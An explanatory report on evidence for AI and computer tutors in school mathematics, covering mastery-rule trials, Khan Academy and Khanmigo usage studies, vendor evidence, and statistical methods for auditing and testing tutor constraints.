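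Among students under the rule, the AI tutor raised the chance of a right answer on the attempt after a mistake by 8.5 percentage points, but students with the tutor took almost three minutes longer to get back to a right answer. On the later test, 40.2% of them correctly answered the practised question from the first exercise, compared with 37.0% of students who had the rule but no AI tutor. This difference just misses statistical significance.

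The researchers' analysis plan, *NUMI, Mastery Learning, and Short-Duration Math Practice* (2026), defines the main comparison as each student's score on the practised topic minus their score on the unpractised one. No combination of rule and tutor clearly improved that measure. The plan is dated 9 April, six days after the test week ended. The three-point gain is therefore better treated as a reason to run another trial than as an established result.

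A single class period is also a hard test for a mastery rule, because students under the rule spent longer on the first exercise and had less time for the second. Over a school year, the rule might help when later topics build on earlier ones, but this trial could not measure that.

Trials of limits on AI help give conflicting results. Walker, Fesler and colleagues summarise several in a November 2026 review for Stanford's AI Hub for Education. In one, 199 US college students learned more from feedback that gave the answer and an explanation immediately than from feedback that began with encouragement and hints. In another, 334 German university students did worse when they had to wait ten minutes for a chatbot than when they could use it from the start. But 105 students in Spain scored higher on a reading test with software deciding when they could use a chatbot than with unlimited access,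 though they scored no higher than students without a chatbot.

These experiments were short, and the participants were adults. In the Turkish high school experiment, the tutor that withheld answers avoided the harm done by the plain chatbot, although that tutor also had teachers' solutions to work from. A rule against early answers may therefore help students who would otherwise copy them, but hold back those who would have studied the explanation.

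### Six hours a year on Khan Academy

Trials can make software look better than it is in ordinary use, because schools volunteer for them and get extra training and support. *Computer-assisted learning in the real world* (Eames and colleagues, 2026) instead uses three years of records from over 200,000 students in US districts that licensed a Khan Academy mathematics programme. A class that practised for 6.6 hours a year, about 11 minutes a week, gained 0.031 SD on a mathematics test compared with no practice. Gains rose roughly in line with use, and the projected gain at the recommended 30 minutes a week was 0.085 SD.

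Nobody assigned classes to practise more or less, and students who practise a lot may simply be more motivated. The researchers therefore used the average practice time of each student's classmates instead of the student's own, and compared the same students and the same teachers across years. Yamkovenko, in *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms*, adds that changes in mathematics practice were unrelated to reading scores, so a general improvement in teaching is a less likely explanation. The estimated effect of Khan Academy would still include the effect of anything else that improved mathematics in the same year, such as a new textbook.

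Yamkovenko and one co-author of the study work for Khan Academy, and another sits on its research advisory board. The *Replication Package for "Computer-Assisted Learning in the Real World"* (2025) makes the code public, but the data belong to Khan Academy and a testing company, so outsiders cannot freely repeat the analysis.

Stanford University's *Even small amounts of online math practice can improve skills* reports that higher-achieving students benefited most from online maths practice, partly because they practised longer and got through more skills. When the researchers measured skills mastered instead of time spent, the benefits were more even across achievement levels. They therefore advise teachers to track students' progress through the programme rather than their minutes.

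That advice is sensible, but counting skills does not remove the gap, since weaker students master fewer of them. The count is also partly a measure of learning itself, because a student who has mastered a skill has usually learned something. And if a school made skills mastered a target, the count could rise without students learning more, as the three-in-a-row record did in NUMI.

### The 5 percent problem

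Earlier studies reported much larger gains because they counted only the students who used a product as its maker recommended. Laurence Holt called this the 5 percent problem in a 2024 Education Next article of the same name. A 2022 study by Khan Academy researchers found a gain of 0.26 SD for the 4.7% of students who practised for at least 30 minutes a week. *Estimating the causal effects of Khan Academy MAP Accelerator across demographic subgroups* (Grimaldi, Weatherholtz and Hill, 2022) appears to describe the same data and gives a sample of 181,000 students, so the 4.7% would be about 8,500 students.

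If the other students had gained nothing, the average gain across all students would have been about 0.01 SD. The later study's projection for 30 minutes a week, 0.085 SD, is about a third of the earlier figure of 0.26 SD. The earlier figure includes some students who practised for much longer than 30 minutes, but part of the difference probably comes from which students chose to practise that much.

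Holt reports similarly low shares for competing products, whose published gains for recommended use ran from 0.14 to 0.22 SD. In Washington, DC, the heaviest Zearn users were more likely to be white or Asian and to live in richer areas, though the Khan Academy study showed no such pattern. A constraint inside a tutor can protect only the students who use the tutor, so a school should check how much each group uses the product before judging its constraints.

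Use has remained low with AI tutors. LA School Report describes a Stanford study of an AI tutoring programme in which students averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another. The schools had expected two sessions of 30 minutes.

A trial in India compared schools that had Khan Academy alone with schools that also had a supervisor in the computer room, who kept use at about an hour a week. Students in the supervised schools scored 0.44 to 0.47 standard deviations higher, according to Khan Academy. Khan Academy's summary gives the number of schools as 74, but the abstract of the trial's paper, *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, gives it as 83. These were residential government schools, where staff may find it easier to set aside time for practice.

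### Practice with and without an AI tutor

Practice was also part of the timetable in the two-year trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's language-model tutor. Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose one or two grades in each of 18 Tennessee middle schools to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in daily remedial mathematics sessions. The other grades kept their usual remedial teaching, which in 14 of the schools included other mathematics software.

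Students in the chosen grades practised for about 30 minutes a week. Their scores rose by 0.02 SD in the first year, which was not significant, and by 0.08 SD in the second. That works out to about 0.007 SD per hour of practice. In the study of 200,000 students, the gain without an AI tutor was about 0.005 SD per hour, and the difference is well within the margin of error.

Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, reported this as no extra benefit from AI. That reading is fair, but no group in the trial used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so a small benefit remains possible. Students gave the tutor few chances to help. Only 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning, and 39.4% were bare answers to the tutor's questions. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically beside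 each exercise, but students did not message it detectably more often.

### Positive, null and negative results elsewhere

Walker and colleagues found 52 studies of generative AI in education that were strong enough to support claims about cause and effect. Of the 32 they added in November 2026, only five tested tools for students in US schools, and most of the others took place in universities. The table lists some of the school studies from their review.

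| What the researchers compared | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Guided Learning in half of mathematics lessons, or ordinary lessons | 1,423 students in grades 7–8, Sierra Leone | Scores up 0.26 SD, with larger gains for stronger students |
| A chatbot with added prompts about study strategies or the value of the subject, or the plain chatbot | 241 students in grades 7–9, Germany | No significant difference in knowledge |
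| AI summaries of homework reports for teachers, or standard reports | 874 US teachers | Students completed more assignments but did not clearly learn more |
| A chatbot to help teachers prepare and assess lessons, or none | 193 teachers and 2,816 students in grades 5–12, Turkey | Lower student motivation and no average change in scores, but lower scores for students of weaker teachers |
| Text problems in ALEKS, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, or graph problems, before and after ChatGPT's release | 3.2 million answers, US grade 5 to college | On supervised questions, the odds of a right answer fell about 25% for text problems relative to graph problems |

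The Sierra Leone gain is large, but the lessons also included work in pairs, goals set by teachers and class discussion, so the software may have caused only part of the gain.

The ALEKS result matters most for constraints. It did not come from a randomised trial, and the change in text problems relative to graph problems may have other causes. But older students also spent less time on text problems when unsupervised, which is consistent with copying from a chatbot. A mastery threshold cannot protect a student whose correct answers came from a chatbot. Occasional supervised questions would give the learner model evidence that a chatbot could not have produced.

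### What companies can show

Schools that ask a company for evidence will often get little about its AI features. EdReports' *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (2026) examined the public claims of ten companies that sell teaching materials in the United States. Only one cited an outside evaluation of how its AI tool affected students' results. Two named an independent evaluator for an AI feature, one that gave a certificate on bias and transparency and one that rated learning quality.

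Several companies pointed to research on an older product rather than on their new AI feature, sometimes on the same web page that advertised the feature. A trial of the older product cannot show what the new feature adds. Companies also offer logins or time on task as proof of quality, but Bellwether (2026) warns that these do not show whether students are learning.

EdReports chose the ten companies itself, read only public material and tested no products. Companies may hold unpublished evidence, and one in ten is not an estimate for the whole market. EdReports also notes that few companies that build on another firm's language model disclose whether they retrained or restricted it, or how well their approach works in practice, so a school would have to ask for audit results.

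### How to audit a rule

An audit checks whether the tutor obeyed its rules, not whether students learned more. It needs a log that records, for each decision, the time, a code for the student, the learner model's estimates, the version of the rules, the available actions, the action taken and any override by a teacher. The log must keep the estimates the tutor used at the time, because recalculating them later with updated numbers can make a decision that obeyed the rules look like a violation, or the reverse.

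A separate program should then apply the rules to the log. If it shares code with the tutor, both may make the same mistake, like the bug in the fractions tutor that went unnoticed for two years. The program can check every decision against a prerequisite rule or a limit of 15 problems with very little computation. But people or a language model have to judge whether replies give answers away, and they usually review only a sample.

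Auditors should count violations separately for each group of students. Suppose a tutor makes 10,000 decisions and breaks a rule ten times, a rate of 0.1%. If all ten fall among the 500 decisions for students who use screen readers, the rate for those students is 2%.

Finding no violations does not prove that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent decisions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

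p = 3/n,

which statisticians call the rule of three. With 95% confidence, the true rate is no higher than this. The last column shows what that limit would mean in a district where the tutor makes 50,000 decisions a day.

| Decisions checked, with no violations | Highest plausible rate | Violations a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 4,750 |
| 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |

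The rule of three assumes that decisions are independent, but a tutor's decisions rarely are, because a fault that affects one student or skill tends to recur. If 3,000 decisions come from 30 students with 100 each, and a tenth of the variation in violations lies between students, they provide about as much information as 275 independent decisions. This raises the limit from 0.1% to about 1.1%. A good sample therefore includes a few decisions from each of many students, across many skills and weeks.

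Judges also miss some violations. If they catch only 80%, finding none in a sample of 3,000 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.125%, instead of 0.1%. An auditor can estimate how many they catch by planting known violations in the sample.

The log should also record how often the rule blocked the tutor's preferred action and how often the tutor used a fallback. A record with no violations is little evidence that the rule works if the tutor never selected a forbidden action. Counting blocked tasks for each group of students would show whether a prerequisite rule makes one group wait much longer than another for new topics.

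### What a trial of a constraint would need

To find out whether a rule helps students, researchers would need to give two randomly chosen groups the same tutor, with the same lessons, chatbot and learner model, and switch the rule on for only one group. NUMI comes closest to this design. It also randomised the AI tutor separately, which showed how the rule worked with and without it.

The comparison is harder with a trained policy, because researchers cannot fairly test a tutor trained with an action mask by removing the mask for half the students. They would need to train one policy with the rule and another without it, putting equal effort into each.

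The outcome should be a test that students take later, without the software. For a prerequisite rule, the test should cover the next topic as well as the one practised. The analysis should count every student assigned to each group, including those who hardly used the tutor. Researchers should also fix or report the total time for both groups, because a rule that adds practice takes time from something else.

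Such a trial would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of d SD at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 16/d²

students. That is roughly 700 per group for an effect the size of Taipei's, 1,600 for 0.10 SD and 6,400 for 0.05 SD. Earlier test scores can halve these numbers if they explain half the variation in results. Assigning whole classes of 25 would multiply them by almost six if a fifth of the variation lies between classes, but it may be unavoidable for a rule that calls the teacher, because a teacher who spends time with one student has less for the others.

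A rule that rarely blocks anything is even harder to test. If it affects one student in ten and helps each of them by 0.2 SD, the average effect is 0.02 SD, and the trial would need 40,000 students per group. When both groups otherwise use the same policy, researchers can avoid this by waiting to randomize each student until the rule is about to block a task for the first time. The comparison then includes only students the rule would affect.

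Schools could not ethically switch off some rules for a trial, such as those that keep a tutor from showing harmful content. Mastery thresholds, prerequisite rules and delays before showing an answer are better candidates for testing, because the evidence for them is mixed and either group might be better off.
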